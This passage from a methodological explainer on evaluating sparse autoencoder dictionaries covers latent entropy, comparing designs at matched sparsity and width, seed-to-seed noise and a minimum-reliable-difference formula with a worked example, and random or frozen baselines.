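A latent's entropy is 0 bits if it fires only on "bank" and 3 bits if it fires equally on eight different tokens. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as we would expect if the latents in those layers represented more abstract concepts. In the randomised models, entropy was generally lower and did not rise in the same way.

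Entropy can't serve as a quality score by itself, because the control also had high entropy, with latents that fired on many tokens for no reason. A latent that is readable and fires on many different tokens is better evidence of a learned concept than one with only one of these properties. Even so, a trained model may have good latents for single words.

Board reconstruction in chess and Othello, and agreement between dictionaries trained with different seeds, separate trained models from random ones more clearly.

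### How to read a difference between two dictionaries

Suppose a new SAE design scores 0.81 on a benchmark and the old one scores 0.80. The two should be compared at the same L0, because many scores rise or fall with sparsity and the new design may score higher only because it uses more latents. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training several SAEs of each design with an L0 between 20 and 200. A lead across most of that range is much better evidence than a lead at one point. The dictionaries should also have the same width and training data.

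The difference should also be larger than the noise in the test. For two single runs of sae-probes with five latents, a gap of 0.01 is slightly above Chanin's minimum of 0.008, but for automated interpretability the same gap is below the minimum of 0.016. Both minimums come from one dictionary, and the noise was up to about twice as large in some of the others Chanin tested.

Repeating only the test isn't enough, because a different training seed can produce a noticeably different dictionary. RAVEL varied by only 0.001 when Chanin rescored the same dictionary, but by 0.049 between the trained SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues. If a developer trains each design with $S$ seeds and $s$ is the typical standard deviation across them, the minimum reliable difference between the two averages is

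$$|\Delta|^*_S = t \times s \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{S}}$$

where $t$ is 2.78 for three seeds and 2.31 for five. This gives about $2.3s$ for three seeds and $1.5s$ for five. (Chanin gives 1.6 and 1.0, which are too low by the same formula.)

For example, suppose the new design scores 0.806, 0.801 and 0.804 with three seeds, and the old one scores 0.800, 0.797 and 0.803. The averages differ by 0.0037. The standard deviation is about 0.0028, which makes the minimum reliable difference 0.0063, so this result doesn't show that the new design is better. The developer could train with more seeds, but should decide which score matters before looking at the results. With 34 scores to choose from, the new design will probably do better on one or two by luck.

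A random baseline shows how much of the score comes from training. In Chanin's reduced test, a random dictionary scored 0.744 on sparse probing and the trained one scored 0.858. A new design that scored 0.870 would increase the gain from training by about 10%, though it would raise the score itself by only about 1%. But if a partly frozen dictionary scored 0.865, the new design's extra freedom would have added only 0.005.

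Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their frozen baselines on the same data and with the same settings as the new SAE, then comparing the SAE with them on each metric separately. Researchers who rely on readable latents as evidence that the model has learned certain concepts should also train a dictionary on a randomised copy of the model. If that dictionary has equally readable latents for the same concepts, the latents probably come from the text rather than from what the model has learned.
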